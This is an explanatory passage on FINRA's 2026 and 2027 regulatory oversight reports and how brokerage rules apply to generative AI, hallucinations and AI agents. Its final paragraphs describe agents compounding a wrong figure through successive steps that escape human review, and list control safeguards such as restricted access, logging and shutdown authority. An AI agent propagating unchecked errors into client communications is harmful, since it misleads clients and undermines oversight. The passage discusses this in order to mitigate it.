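The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, publishes a yearly report on the risks it sees. The 2026 edition, released on December 9, 2025, has a separate section on generative AI that greatly expands on the previous year's coverage, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

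That section, FINRA's *GenAI*, explains that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool, and it creates no special rule against hallucinations. Rule 3110, for example, requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. If the firm uses AI as part of that system, its procedures may need to address the model's accuracy and reliability. The rules on communications, record-keeping and fair dealing can also apply when a firm uses AI.

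FINRA defines hallucinations more broadly than most detectors do, as information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information", whether or not a retrieved passage supports it. Halden's outdated 9 percent and the true 9 percent given without mentioning the one-off gain are both hallucinations under this definition. A firm that measures only groundedness would count neither, so its hallucination rate would understate the risk that FINRA describes.

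The most common use of generative AI among the firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them, the first of which is the task that Lee and colleagues tested. FINRA suggests that firms consider several precautions:

- testing a model's accuracy and reliability before relying on it
- storing prompts and outputs, and recording which version of the model produced them
- having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias

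These are suggestions, and the section sets no maximum error rate or minimum share of answers that people must review. A firm could follow all of them and still give its reviewers only the passages that the model used.

FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25 percent of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's report warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors while working with little or no human checking. An agent might put Halden's 9 percent margin into a valuation, then use the valuation in a note to clients. Each later step would agree with the one before it, so a reviewer who saw only the finished note would have little reason to suspect the margin.

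Almazora lists safeguards that include limiting an agent's access to other systems, keeping it away from trading and payments, logging its activity in detail, and giving someone clear authority to shut it down. Limited access reduces the damage from a wrong figure but doesn't reveal the error. Logs can help reveal it if they include the retrieved passages and their filing dates. When Halden files its amendment, the firm can search those logs for every answer that used the original 378 million and send the recipients a correction.
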